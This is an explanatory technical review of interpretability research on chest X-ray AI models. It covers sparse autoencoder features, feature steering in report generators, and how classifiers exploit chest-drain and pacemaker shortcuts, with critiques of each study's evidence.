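Both tests need to account for negation. "No pleural effusion" is one of the most common phrases in these reports, and the feature's name, "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies", doesn't indicate whether it is active on that phrase. The feature is active on 1.2% of tokens, or between two and three per example. MAIRA-2 splits "pleural effusion" into four tokens, so a feature active on all four at every mention, including the negative ones, would probably be active more often. This feature may respond only to effusions that are present, or only to one or two of the phrase's tokens.

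Anyone with access to MAIRA-2 and suitable films can run these tests, since Microsoft Research has released the dictionary with the names and scores of its features. Films from the MIMIC-CXR test set would be the safest choice, because the dictionary was trained only on that collection and, according to the model card, may reconstruct activations from other collections less well. PadChest's finer labels would make it better for pacemakers if the reconstruction error on its films is acceptable.

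### Repeated names and feature splitting

The poster for *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* lists "many redundant descriptions" among the difficulties and attributes them to feature splitting and composition. Composition merges several concepts into one feature, as with the joined names in MedSAE. An example here is the feature for "congestion, cardiomegaly, or pleural effusion", which has an F1 of 0.78. Because of the repetition, the 288 well-named features represent considerably fewer than 288 concepts. For example, nine of the 32 device names describe the placement of devices, tubes or lines in general and are hard to tell apart.

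Several concepts have a common feature and a rarer one with nearly the same name:

| Concept | Common feature: tokens (F1) | Rarer feature: tokens (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 27,373 (0.80) | 831 (0.85) |
| Raised hemidiaphragm | 14,739 (0.82) | 159 (0.97) |
| Tortuous aorta | 11,796 (0.86) | 322 (0.93) |
| Endotracheal tube | 11,306 (0.80) | 4,912 (0.87) |
| Atelectasis | 3,349 (0.88) | 533 (0.94) |

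If the features' index numbers follow the nested groups, which seems likely, all five common features are in the innermost group and all five rarer ones are in the outer groups. The nested design is meant to put general concepts in the inner groups and special cases in the outer ones, and it may have partly done so here despite the reversed group sizes. The pattern isn't universal, since two features for an enlarged heart both have numbers from the innermost group. The rarer features' higher scores mean little, because the researchers added lower-scoring features to the list only if they were common.

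The way the features were named could also have made their names similar. GPT-4o had to give the shortest explanation it could, which removes details that might distinguish two features, and it had no images. Suppose one atelectasis feature responded to the image and another to the word. Both would be active in reports that mention atelectasis, so GPT-4o would give them the same name. The shared name would hide an important difference between image and text, and no splitting would have taken place.

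Two features that result from splitting should have similar directions, which a researcher can check from the released dictionary's decoder alone, without patient data. The tokens on which they are active would then show how they divide the concept. If the rarer pacemaker feature is active only where the common one is too, it probably adds a detail. If the common one is inactive exactly where the rarer one is active, the rarer feature has absorbed part of the concept.

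The common pacemaker feature needs this check most. It is active on 5.5% of tokens, or about 12 per example averaged over all patients. Only a minority of patients have a pacemaker or defibrillator, so the feature must either be active through much of their reports or also respond to other things. Its name is based on activations in the top tenth of its range and may not fit the weaker ones, which are far more numerous.

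## Changing a feature and watching the output

Features are named for what they correlate with. MAIRA-2's pleural effusion feature, for example, tends to be active where a report discusses effusions, but the model's later layers may not use it. A researcher can test this by changing the feature and comparing the outputs for the same X-ray and prompt. This technique, called steering, gives stronger evidence than a name because only the feature is changed between the two runs. In chest X-ray models, steering a feature often changes the output, but seldom only in the way its name suggests.

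### Two ways to change a feature

The simpler operation adds the feature's decoder direction *d*ᵢ, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the activation *x*:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive α should introduce or strengthen the concept, and a negative α should weaken or remove it.

The other operation edits the sparse code. The researcher changes some of the strengths *h* to get a new list *h̃*. The decoder turns both lists back into activations, and only the difference between the two goes into the model:

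$$x' = x + \alpha\,\big(\hat{x}(\tilde h) - \hat{x}(h)\big) = x + \alpha \sum_i (\tilde h_i - h_i)\, d_i$$

No dictionary rebuilds an activation perfectly, but the part it misses is the same for both lists, so taking the difference cancels it out. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried mixing the rebuilt activation itself into the model, and the results got much worse once it made up a quarter or more of the mix.

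The earlier example with three concepts shows how the operations differ. An image with a pacemaker of strength 2 and an effusion of strength 1 had the activation (2.6, 0.8). Editing the effusion's strength from 1 to 0, with α = 1, subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (2, 0), the activation for the pacemaker alone. Adding the effusion direction with a coefficient of −10 gives (−3.4, −7.2), which no combination of the three concepts could produce. The model's later layers have never received such an activation, so their response may be poor evidence about effusions. Editing by multiplying a feature's strength cannot introduce an absent finding, because doubling zero gives zero, so a researcher who wants to introduce one has to set the feature to a fixed value.

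Both operations leave the model's weights unchanged, unlike methods that remove a model's reliance on chest drains during training. Both also need a control, because any large change to an activation can alter the output, as the results from Harrison.ai's model suggested. A convincing experiment would show that the target concept changes, that the rest of the output stays the same, and that an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have the same effect.

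### Redrawing a film with one feature changed

RAD-DINO outputs only numbers, so it has no report or diagnosis to compare before and after an edit. Abdulaal and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model to turn RAD-DINO's class tokens back into X-ray images. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a class token. They trained it on 90% of MIMIC-CXR, and it produces images 128 pixels wide.

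To edit a film, the researchers pass its class token through SAE-Rad, set one feature to a fixed value, and decode the result. They then correct for the reconstruction error and have the diffusion model generate an image from the new token. The paper's appendix prints the correction with a sign that would double the error instead of cancelling it, which is probably a typo. They did this for two features, one for pacemakers and one for cardiomegaly, which they identified from the films that activated each one most. Setting a feature to 15 should add the finding, and setting it to 0 should remove it. Subtracting one image from the other should then outline the pacemaker or the enlarged heart.

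The paper shows one row of pictures for each feature, and Abdulaal and colleagues judge that both edits worked. They call the experiment qualitative and report no measurements, such as how many films they edited or how often a pacemaker appeared.

The edited films add information to the galleries of top films. A gallery compares different patients, who differ in many ways, while an edit changes one feature and keeps the rest of the token the same. If the cardiomegaly feature also represented the calcified aorta of old age, for instance, the redrawn film might show it.

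But the edit happens after RAD-DINO has run, so it can't show that RAD-DINO uses the feature. Only the diffusion model's output changes, and that model learned from the same films what usually goes with each kind of token. Like a probe, the experiment shows that the direction carries information about pacemakers in a form another network can use.

The reversibility test is also weaker than it sounds. If a feature was inactive to begin with, setting it to 15 and then back to 0 is guaranteed to restore the original code. Little can be inferred about the other 49,150 features from two that someone picked by eye.

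A researcher could easily add measurements by raising the cardiomegaly feature in steps on a few hundred films and calculating the ratio of heart width to chest width in each redrawn film. The ratio should rise with the feature. The researcher could also check whether the films begin to look like portable ones, which magnify the heart. Fine wires would be harder to study, because each pixel covers about 3 mm of a film 40 cm wide.

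### Steering MAIRA-2's reports

When a model writes reports, a researcher can compare those it writes with and without a change to a feature. For *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 by adding one feature's direction at layer 15, at every token of the prompt and of the generated report. They tried coefficients from 1 to 100 and settled on 10 and −10. The activations have an average length of 22.3, so if the directions have length 1, as is usual, each addition is almost half as long as the average activation.

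They steered 67 of their 74 selected features on 7,906 studies. They made the selection favourable to see how well steering could work at its best.

GPT-4o compared each steered report with the unsteered one and gave two scores from 0 to 1. The on-target score measures how much the report changed toward the concept the feature is named after, and the off-target score measures how much else changed. Any score above 0.1 counted as a change. GPT-4o did not see the film, so neither score measures whether the steered report is correct.

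Purely on-target changes were rare. At a coefficient of 10, the best feature, one for clear lungs, produced them in 11.3% of studies. For the effusion feature, 27.4% of studies had both on-target and off-target changes. For some features, including those for rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone calls about findings, more than half of the reports changed off target and almost none on target. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change.

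These are some of the examples in the paper:

| Feature | Coefficient | Main changes to the report | On-target, off-target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 10 | Drops a new opacity suspected to be pneumonia | 1.0, 0.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 10 | Adds a small left effusion and reinterprets an opacity | 1.0, 0.2 |
| Positions of pacemaker leads | 10 | Adds a pacemaker, drops an implanted port, moves the tip of a stomach tube into the heart | 0.3, 0.7 |
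| Findings notified by telephone | 10 | Adds a pneumothorax and a second effusion | 0.1, 0.7 |
| Congestion, cardiomegaly or effusion | −10 | Drops all three | 1.0, 0.1 |
| Positioning of devices | −10 | Replaces a pacemaker with "Left shoulder in situ", drops cardiomegaly | 1.0, 0.3 |
| Pacemaker presence | −10 | Keeps the pacemaker, drops calcification of the aorta | 0.0, 0.2 |

The top row has perfect scores, but the steered report no longer mentions a possible pneumonia. Successful steering shows only that changing the feature changed the model's output as intended, and a clinician would want the report to be based on the image.

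Adding the more common pacemaker feature, for lead positions, made the report mention a pacemaker, but it also put the tip of a nasogastric tube, which runs from the nose to the stomach, in the right atrium. Pacemaker leads do end there, so the steering seems to have introduced a lead's location and attached it to the wrong device. Subtracting the rarer feature, for the presence of a pacemaker, left the sentence about the pacemaker unchanged. The feature's name predicts its activity well, so it tracks the concept, but the model didn't need it to mention the pacemaker in this report. The common feature may carry the same information, which subtracting both at once would test.

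### An effusion added to a report

In the effusion example, the original report describes a normal heart, a patchy opacity at the base of the left lung that may be a developing infection, and no effusion or pneumothorax. With the effusion direction added, MAIRA-2 reports a small left pleural effusion. The opacity is now "minimal" and "streaky" and may reflect atelectasis, though the report doesn't rule out infection. The findings of a normal heart and no pneumothorax don't change.

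The film was the same in both runs, so steering alone produced the effusion. This is good evidence that the later layers respond to the direction by adding an effusion rather than an unrelated finding. The effusion is on the left, where the opacity already was. The feature's name doesn't specify a side, so the model may have matched the effusion to the opacity, although one example can't show this.

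Bouzid and colleagues attribute the change from infection to atelectasis to the fact that effusions and atelectasis often occur together. The feature's direction might represent atelectasis as well as effusion, or MAIRA-2 might have mentioned atelectasis because it had already written "small left pleural effusion" when it reached the opacity. To test this, a researcher could type the effusion sentence into an unsteered report and let the model continue. If atelectasis still appears, the change came from the text rather than the feature's direction.

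The example doesn't show whether the feature represents fluid on the film or words about fluid, because a feature that only made the word "effusion" more likely would have produced the same sentence.

### Why so many changes miss the target

Some of the poor results come from how the study counts success. Bouzid and colleagues point out that adding effusion to a report that already describes effusions on both sides should change nothing. The same is true of removing scoliosis from a report that never mentioned it. Some of the 35% of reports that didn't change were therefore correct. The problem is worse with negative coefficients, which are meant to remove a finding, because most findings are absent from most reports. Counting only the reports in which the change was possible would give a fairer figure.

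Short original reports inflate the measured off-target changes. If MAIRA-2 wrote only "No significant interval change" without steering but gave a full description when steered, everything in that description counts as off target.

The team also suggests deeper causes. The features may mix several concepts, or the model may not represent the concepts linearly. The method is also crude because it adds the same vector at every token, including those in the patient's history and in sentences about bones. Bouzid and colleagues think it would help to choose which tokens to change and by how much.

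Some changes may seem unrelated to a feature only because the feature has the wrong name. Steering the telephone feature added a pneumothorax, an extra effusion and a remark about tips in the esophagus. Radiologists telephone the ward about urgent findings, which can include a new pneumothorax or a misplaced tube. The feature may represent findings that prompt a call, and GPT-4o may have named it after the call because all the examples shared that wording.

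That example also shows why a random control is important. Steering the telephone feature added an effusion to the output, even though the feature's name has nothing to do with effusions. Effusions are common in this data, and a model disrupted by a large vector may well produce common findings. Without results for random directions of the same length, nobody can tell how much of the effusion feature's 27.4% is specific to that feature.

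Features that steered well with a coefficient of 10 also tended to steer well with −10, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two on-target scores. Bouzid and colleagues take this as a sign that the features behave roughly linearly, even far below the strengths at which they normally operate. Among 50 well-named features, those that were active more often also tended to steer better (correlation 0.40), which the team attributes to the model having learned them better. Both patterns could also be explained by how broad the features' names are. "Interval change in disease findings" applies to almost any report, so there is usually something to add or remove, while rib fractures come up far less often.

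### Choosing features by their effect on errors

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose features by the effect of removing them, which avoided the problem of names. They started with about 500 features per layer whose average activation differed most between reports with many errors and those with few. They then set each feature to zero in turn, had the model rewrite 100 reports, and counted the errors again. GREEN, a language model trained to compare radiology reports, sorted the errors into false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. They listed a feature for suppression if removing it lowered the number of errors, and for boosting if removing it raised the number.

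At test time they edited the sparse code at four layers, setting the suppressed features to zero and doubling the boosted ones, then added a fraction α of the decoded difference. For RadVLM, α was 0.2, so the edit weakened or strengthened each edited feature's contribution by only a fifth. For LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, it was 0.5.

The GREEN score is the number of matching findings *M* divided by the sum of matching findings and significant errors *E*:

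$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M + E}$$

On 3,314 test films from MIMIC-CXR, the score rose from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne. The study breaks down the errors only for RadVLM. It also applied the same features and settings, without retraining, to 3,307 films from IU-Xray, a collection from Indiana.

| RadVLM's errors | MIMIC-CXR: before, after | IU-Xray: before, after |
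|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305, 6,417 | 2,140, 2,363 |
| Missed findings | 7,888, 7,234 | 6,498, 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040, 1,208 | 203, 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881, 953 | 310, 245 |
| Errors about earlier films | 265, 202 | 414, 317 |
| All significant errors | 15,379, 16,014 | 9,565, 8,852 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the steered model missed 654 fewer findings but reported 1,112 more false ones, and its total number of errors rose by 635. Its GREEN score still improved because a recovered finding adds one match and removes one error, while a false finding only adds an error. For example, a report with three matches, two missed findings and one false finding scores 3/6, or 50%. If the model recovers one missed finding and adds one false one, the score rises to 4/7, or 57%, with the same number of errors.

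The lower the GREEN score, the more false findings a report can add without lowering it. The score stays the same when each recovered finding comes with 1/GREEN new errors, or about 3.6 errors at a score of 27.7%. RadVLM added only about 2.1 errors of location, severity or false findings for each missed finding it avoided, so a higher score is expected. This does not establish whether patients are better off. On IU-Xray the balance was much better, with 850 fewer missed findings, 223 more false ones and 713 fewer errors in total. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the shorter reports there.

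They interpret the extra false findings on MIMIC-CXR as a by-product of more complete reporting rather than dangerous fabrication. Their examples include both. In one IU-Xray case, the steered report included a dialysis catheter that the original had missed, and correctly located its tip in the right atrium. In another, the original report correctly described a catheter in an otherwise normal chest. Steering added a false effusion and false atelectasis, and the report's score fell from 100% to 20%.

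### What the selected features represent

Nobody named these features after findings, so a better score doesn't show that any clinical concept has its own feature. The closest to a device feature is one in RadVLM that is most active on phrases such as "lead tip in the distal SVC" and "right-sided Swan-Ganz catheter". Setting it to zero removed 0.16 false findings per report. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that it makes the model write confident stock phrases about devices that the image may not support. If so, the feature represents a way of writing about devices more than the devices themselves.

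Such figures for single features are uncertain. Each comes from 100 reports, so 0.16 means 16 errors, and the team picked the largest effects out of hundreds. Some counts also look odd. At layer 24, removing a feature increased false findings for 494 of the 500 features tested. Removing almost any active feature probably disturbs the model a little, since it seems unlikely that nearly all of them protect against false findings. At layer 16, removing a feature reduced severity errors for 450 of the 500. All 500 were compared with the same 100 unsteered reports, so if those happened to contain more severity errors than usual, almost any change would have looked like an improvement. Steering an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the reported effects comes from selection.

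The same doubt applies to the comparison between models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues averaged the effects of each model's top features on the four error types. The profiles of the features to boost had cosine similarities of 0.91–0.95 across the three models, while the similarity for the features to suppress was as low as 0.25, between LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They conclude that the models share the mechanisms of good reporting but make errors through different ones. But features with the same profile can represent different things. If removing almost any useful feature mainly causes false and missed findings, the boost profiles will match even when the models share no mechanism. The features to suppress still have to be found separately for each model.

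### A feature for the wording of the question

The best-controlled intervention on a chest X-ray model changes a feature unrelated to the X-ray itself. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied why medical models change their answers when someone rewords a question. For example, MedGemma 4B answered yes to "Can you see cardiomegaly?" but no when asked about evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette on the same X-ray.

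They collected 158 such reversals and compared the activations for the two wordings at layer 17, using a ready-made dictionary from Google. According to the paper's main text, the dictionary was trained on Gemma 2, but the appendix lists it as "gemma-scope-2-4b-it", where the 2 appears to be the version of the dictionary collection. Gemma 3 had a model with 4 billion parameters and Gemma 2 did not, so the dictionary was most likely trained on Gemma 3. Either way, it was trained on a general model rather than MedGemma, but it still reconstructs MedGemma's activations well, leaving only 0.54% of the variance unexplained.

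The strength of feature 3818 often differed greatly between formal and casual wordings. It was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". The word "evidence" did not explain the difference, because when both wordings contained it, the strength was 342 for the formal question and 68 for the casual one. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature represents formal phrasing and makes the model less likely to say yes.

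To test this, they subtracted the feature's change in strength from the activation for the reworded question. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between yes and no, and in 23 of the 158 cases it restored the original answer. The effect was about the same for cardiomegaly, effusion, atelectasis and pneumothorax, as expected for a feature that represents phrasing. However, the explanation doesn't fit every case. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers no to the casual question about atelectasis and yes to the formal one.

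They then set the feature to zero for every question. The flip rate in the table is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changed the answer.

| Change | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| A control feature of similar strength set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Questions rewritten to a fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
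| Feature 3818 set to zero and questions rewritten | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Unlike the MAIRA-2 experiment, this one included a control feature, which was about as active as feature 3818. Removing the control feature did almost nothing, so the drop in flips isn't just the result of disturbing the model, although one control feature is a small sample. With feature 3818 removed, the answers also depended slightly more on the film. The share that stayed the same when a blank image replaced the film fell from 66.4% to 63.1%.

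There are two reasons for caution. First, the table covers 4,407 questions from MIMIC-CXR, but the final benchmark has only 3,266, after another language model rejected rewordings that changed the meaning. The experiment seems to have used the earlier set, so some of the prevented flips may have been reasonable answers to a different question. Second, if the feature makes the model reluctant to say yes, removing it should produce more false positives. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure false positives and false negatives separately, so the small loss of accuracy could hide a larger shift from false negatives to false positives.

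Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" achieved two thirds of the same reduction with less than half the loss in accuracy, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

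## Devices that give the diagnosis away: chest drains and pacemakers

Doctors usually treat a large pneumothorax with a chest drain, which lets the air out. On the next X-ray the tube is bright, while the remaining air may show only as a thin line. A classifier trained to detect pneumothorax on such X-rays can do well by detecting the tube. The drain is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease.

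A classifier could help most with patients who have no drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, and a pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated. A classifier that has learned to detect drains will tend to miss untreated patients, but its overall score can still be high if most of the test patients with pneumothorax had been treated.

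### How the drain shortcut came to light

A radiologist reviewing the mistakes of a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on NIH-CXR14, found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were on films without a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

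These figures don't quite fit together. If the researchers compared both groups with the same negative films, the overall AUROC must be the average of the two group scores, weighted by group size. The share with drains is 80% in the paper, which would give 0.91. In the data that Pedersen and colleagues used for their MedCLIP probes, 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax test films (63%) have a drain, which would give 0.88. The gap between the groups doesn't depend on this share.

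The 2019 paper also clustered the network's final activations for the pneumothorax films, without using the drain labels. Drains were present on 84% of the films in the cluster with few errors and on 17% of those in the cluster with many. But activations that close to the output mostly reflect the network's score for pneumothorax. If drains raise that score, clustering will split the films this way even if the network has no separate representation of drains.

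Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), using a network trained on up to 24,000 CheXpert films. Two data science students labelled the drains on the CheXpert test films. Each test set had 300 films with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. The sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax films that showed a drain. The right-hand column gives the score of a hypothetical classifier that detects only drains, and does so perfectly.

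| Positives with a drain | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on NIH-CXR14 | Pure drain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The real network clearly detects more than drains, since it scores above 0.50 in the bottom row. When the team increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 films, the gap between the top and bottom rows on CheXpert narrowed only slightly, from 10 points to 8. Pedersen and colleagues report that six encoders trained with text, including MedCLIP, also do better on films with drains.

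None of these comparisons fully proves that the networks use the drain. Doctors tend to drain only large pneumothoraces, so the air itself may be easier to see on films with a drain. A cleaner test separates the two cues by comparing films of an untreated pneumothorax with films that show a drain but no pneumothorax.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert films chosen so that 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. Its AUROC was 0.995 on films with both a drain and a pneumothorax or neither, and 0.23 on films with only one of the two. When a patient with only a drain was paired with a patient with only a pneumothorax, the network gave the patient with the drain the higher score about 77% of the time. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain that. The test compared only 25 films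 with 25 others, but 0.23 is far enough below 0.5 to rule out chance.

### Pacemakers and the enlarged heart

A model could likewise use pacemakers as a sign of cardiomegaly. A pacemaker corrects the heart's rhythm and doesn't enlarge the heart, but many patients with heart failure have both an enlarged heart and a pacemaker.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, looked for such cues in a DenseNet-121 trained on PadChest. They used SHAP, a method that hides many different combinations of small regions of a film and estimates each region's contribution from the changes in output. In their example, both the region with the pacemaker and the heart raised the predicted probability of cardiomegaly. They don't count how often this happens across films with pacemakers, so the example doesn't show how much the network relies on pacemakers overall.

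A pixel map of this kind measures how pixels affect the network's output, which naming an internal feature does not do. But the map applies to one film and gives only a location. The network might have turned those pixels into a direction for pacemakers, a direction for any metal object, or a general sign of old age. A feature has the same direction on every film, so a researcher can count the films that activate it, compare them with labels, and remove it from all of them at once. To connect the map to features, a researcher could find the dictionary features active on the patches showing the pacemaker, remove them, and see whether the cardiomegaly score falls.

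Hiding regions can also mislead, because a black patch over the collarbone is unlike anything in the training data and may itself cause part of the change in output. Sourget and colleagues add that a map of one film may miss cues spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

Such cues probably exist in PadChest. The team trained and tested networks on films with a black rectangle over the lungs and much of the heart, and the networks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for each of five findings. A radiology resident who saw films with the lungs hidden found only two of 35 findings. Birth year, sex and beam direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.77 for cardiomegaly, so some of the information may come from signs of age or from the way the film was taken. On complete films from NIH-CXR14, the networks trained without lungs had an AUROC of only 0.54 for cardiomegaly.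 A pacemaker looks much the same at any hospital, so pacemakers were probably not the main cue these networks had learned.

Image editing also hints at a link between pacemakers and heart size. *PRISM* (2025) uses a diffusion model to redraw X-rays according to text instructions. When instructed to remove cardiomegaly, the model also removed the pacemaker but kept the tubes and heart-monitoring stickers. It kept the pacemaker when instructed to remove an effusion from a film that also showed cardiomegaly, so it doesn't erase pacemakers every time it redraws a film. These are only a few example images, though, and a diagnostic classifier might not have learned the same association as the image generator.

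### A readout that is not allowed to use drains

The experiment that most directly connects drains to internal features comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the drain shortcut as strong as possible and then tried to stop a classifier from using it.

They kept RAD-DINO frozen, averaged its output tokens into a vector *z* of 768 numbers, and trained a linear readout on *z* to detect pneumothorax. The training set had 1,152 CheXpert films, each from a different patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the readout could fit the labels by detecting either one.

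The remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. If *w* is the readout's weight vector and *v* is a direction of length 1 that stands for drains, the simplest version minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If *w* · *v* is zero, moving an activation along *v* doesn't change the readout's score. The activations themselves stay the same, so the drain is still readable from them. Another version, Gradient × Input, multiplies *w* · *v* by how far each film's activation extends along *v* before squaring.

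Fel and colleagues set *v* to the difference-of-means direction for drains, which they computed from 600 films, 150 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax. This balance is essential because subtracting the means in the 1,152 training films would give the drain direction plus the pneumothorax direction, and the penalty would then also suppress the evidence for the disease.

On balanced films, the difference of means estimates the direction in which activations move when a drain is added, which makes it a better choice for *v* than the weight vector of a drain probe. The probe's weights are fitted to make drains as easy as possible to read, so they generally point in a different direction, away from anything that interferes with the reading. Suppose, for example, that a pneumothorax adds (1, 0) to the activation and a drain adds (1.2, 1.6). A probe that detects drains and ignores pneumothorax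 has weights along (0, 1), while the difference of means points along (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the readout's scores after training only on films that show both or neither, with the decision threshold halfway between those two groups.

| Film shows | No penalty, threshold 3.7 | Penalty along the probe, threshold 1.1 | Penalty along the difference of means, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 7.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
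| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax only | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Drain only | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the readout misses the untreated pneumothorax and raises a false alarm for the drain. A penalty along the probe's direction fixes neither error, because a drain also moves the activation along the first number, which the readout can still use. A penalty along the difference of means fixes both.

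### Finding the drain features with a language model

The difference of means requires someone to know about the shortcut and label it. Fel and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary and a language model could find it. For the dictionary, they trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's output tokens, with 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They kept the 120 features whose strongest activation on a film best separated the pneumothorax films from the others in the confounded training set.

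Claude Opus 5.5 scored each of the 120 features using the five training films that activated the feature most, with the active patches highlighted. Claude received no drain labels or statistics about the feature. The team ran this with two different prompts and kept the features that scored at least 8 out of 10.

| | Tube prompt | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the shortcut | Every pneumothorax film in training has a drain | A spurious cue is anything that goes with the label without being evidence of pneumothorax; drains are not mentioned |
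| Features kept | 24 | 38 |
| Examples | Drains and tubes at various angles and positions | Drains, ECG leads, burned-in text such as "portable", image borders |

Eighteen features were on both lists. Across the two prompts, Claude flagged 44 of the 120 features that best separated this training set, more than a third, as apparent shortcuts. The general prompt is the more interesting test, because Claude found the drains without a hint, along with cues that a researcher thinking only of drains would have missed. For example, a label such as "portable" often marks a film from a very ill patient.

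The feature names have the same weakness as SAE-Rad's because they are based on a few examples that activate each feature most strongly and none where it is inactive. The highlighted patches help because they let Claude see which structure the feature responded to instead of guessing from the whole film. These films have drain labels, so a researcher could also measure how well each of the 24 tube features separates films with drains from films without.

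To turn a list of features into a direction, the team scored each of the 600 balanced films by how strongly it activated the listed features. Among the films with pneumothorax, and separately among those without, they treated the top 40% as having the cue and the bottom 40% as lacking it. This gave 240 pairs, and the direction was the average difference within a pair.

Parts of this experiment needed drain labels, although Fel and colleagues describe it as working without drain annotation. The direction didn't require them, but assembling 600 films with equal numbers in each group did, and so did choosing the settings by their accuracy on those groups in the validation set. In a hospital where every pneumothorax film shows a drain, the top and bottom 40% of those films would differ in something other than whether a drain is present. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise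 a shortcut among a dictionary's features, but not yet that the whole repair can run without anyone labelling the shortcut.

### What the penalty achieved on 100 patients

The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax. Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

- **Ordinary training on the confounded films:** 33.3%
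- **The same readout trained on films balanced across the groups:** 56.0%
- **Penalty along the drain direction from labelled films:** most of the gap between these two figures closed
- **Penalty along several directions from Claude's features:** as good as balanced training or better for several versions of the penalty, including the simple one and Gradient × Input

An accuracy of 33.3% on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing, so the readout was systematically wrong in at least one group. Restricting its access to the drain directions recovered much of the lost accuracy, with the encoder, films and labels unchanged. This is better evidence that the readout used those directions than a probe can give. The evidence applies to this readout, which the researchers deliberately trained to have the problem, and not to RAD-DINO itself.

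With 25 patients in a group, each patient changes accuracy by four percentage points. The gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is fewer than six patients, and a single patient could account for a result slightly above 56.0%. The figures are averages over three training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having so few patients. If a group's accuracy is 56%, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 73%. The evidence that the penalty beats balanced training is therefore weak, but it is fairly safe to say that the penalty helps, because the results agree across several versions of it and two sources of directions.

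Reporting the lowest accuracy among four small groups also biases the figure downward. If the true accuracy were 65% in every group, the lowest of the four would still average about 55%. The balanced readout may therefore be somewhat better than 56.0% suggests, but it isn't a good detector of pneumothorax. Matching it means that the shortcut no longer reduces accuracy much, but a clinically useful classifier would need to be far more accurate.

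### Why eight directions worked better than one

Penalising eight directions gave better results than penalising one, both for Claude's features and for the labelled drains. The first direction is the average difference between the paired films, and the other seven are the directions in which individual pairs deviate most from that average.

One explanation is that drains enter on the left or the right, run upwards or downwards, and cover different patches of the film. Suppose a left drain moves the activation along (1, 0) and a right drain along (0, 1). If the two are equally common, their average direction is (0.71, 0.71). A readout with weights (1, −1) doesn't respond to this average, so it incurs no penalty, yet it counts a left drain as evidence for pneumothorax and a right drain as evidence against it. The readout can use drains this way whenever one side is more informative in the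 training data, unless the penalty covers both directions.

On this view, "chest drain" covers a family of appearances, which RAD-DINO's embedding represents with several directions that share a common part rather than with a single drain feature. The 24 tube features also fit this view, although a large dictionary often splits a concept into many entries even when one would do. If removing one drain feature left the diagnosis unchanged, that would not show that the classifier ignores drains, because the remaining features might carry enough of the information, as the two pacemaker features in MAIRA-2 may do.

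Fel and colleagues offer another explanation, that the eight directions cover several shortcuts at once. Patients with drains also tend to have ECG leads and films marked "portable", so pairs of films chosen to differ in drains will differ in these too. The tube and general prompts led to similar accuracy, but this doesn't settle the question because the extra directions come from differences between whole films, not from the tube features themselves.

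The largest differences between pairs will partly reflect body size, age and posture, which differ between any two patients. Penalising those directions might also help because the readout has 768 weights and only 1,152 training films, so it benefits from having fewer ways to fit them. Penalising eight directions taken from randomly paired films would show how much of the gain comes from this.

A measurement in the paper supports a real connection with drains. Together, the eight directions from the tube features capture 98% of the length of the drain direction computed from labelled films, as do those from the general prompt. Eight random directions in the 768-dimensional space would capture about 10%. The overlap is somewhat inflated because both sets of directions come from the same 600 films and would share any chance differences among them, but Claude's selection still clearly recovered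 the direction given by the drain labels.

### Correcting the score instead of the features

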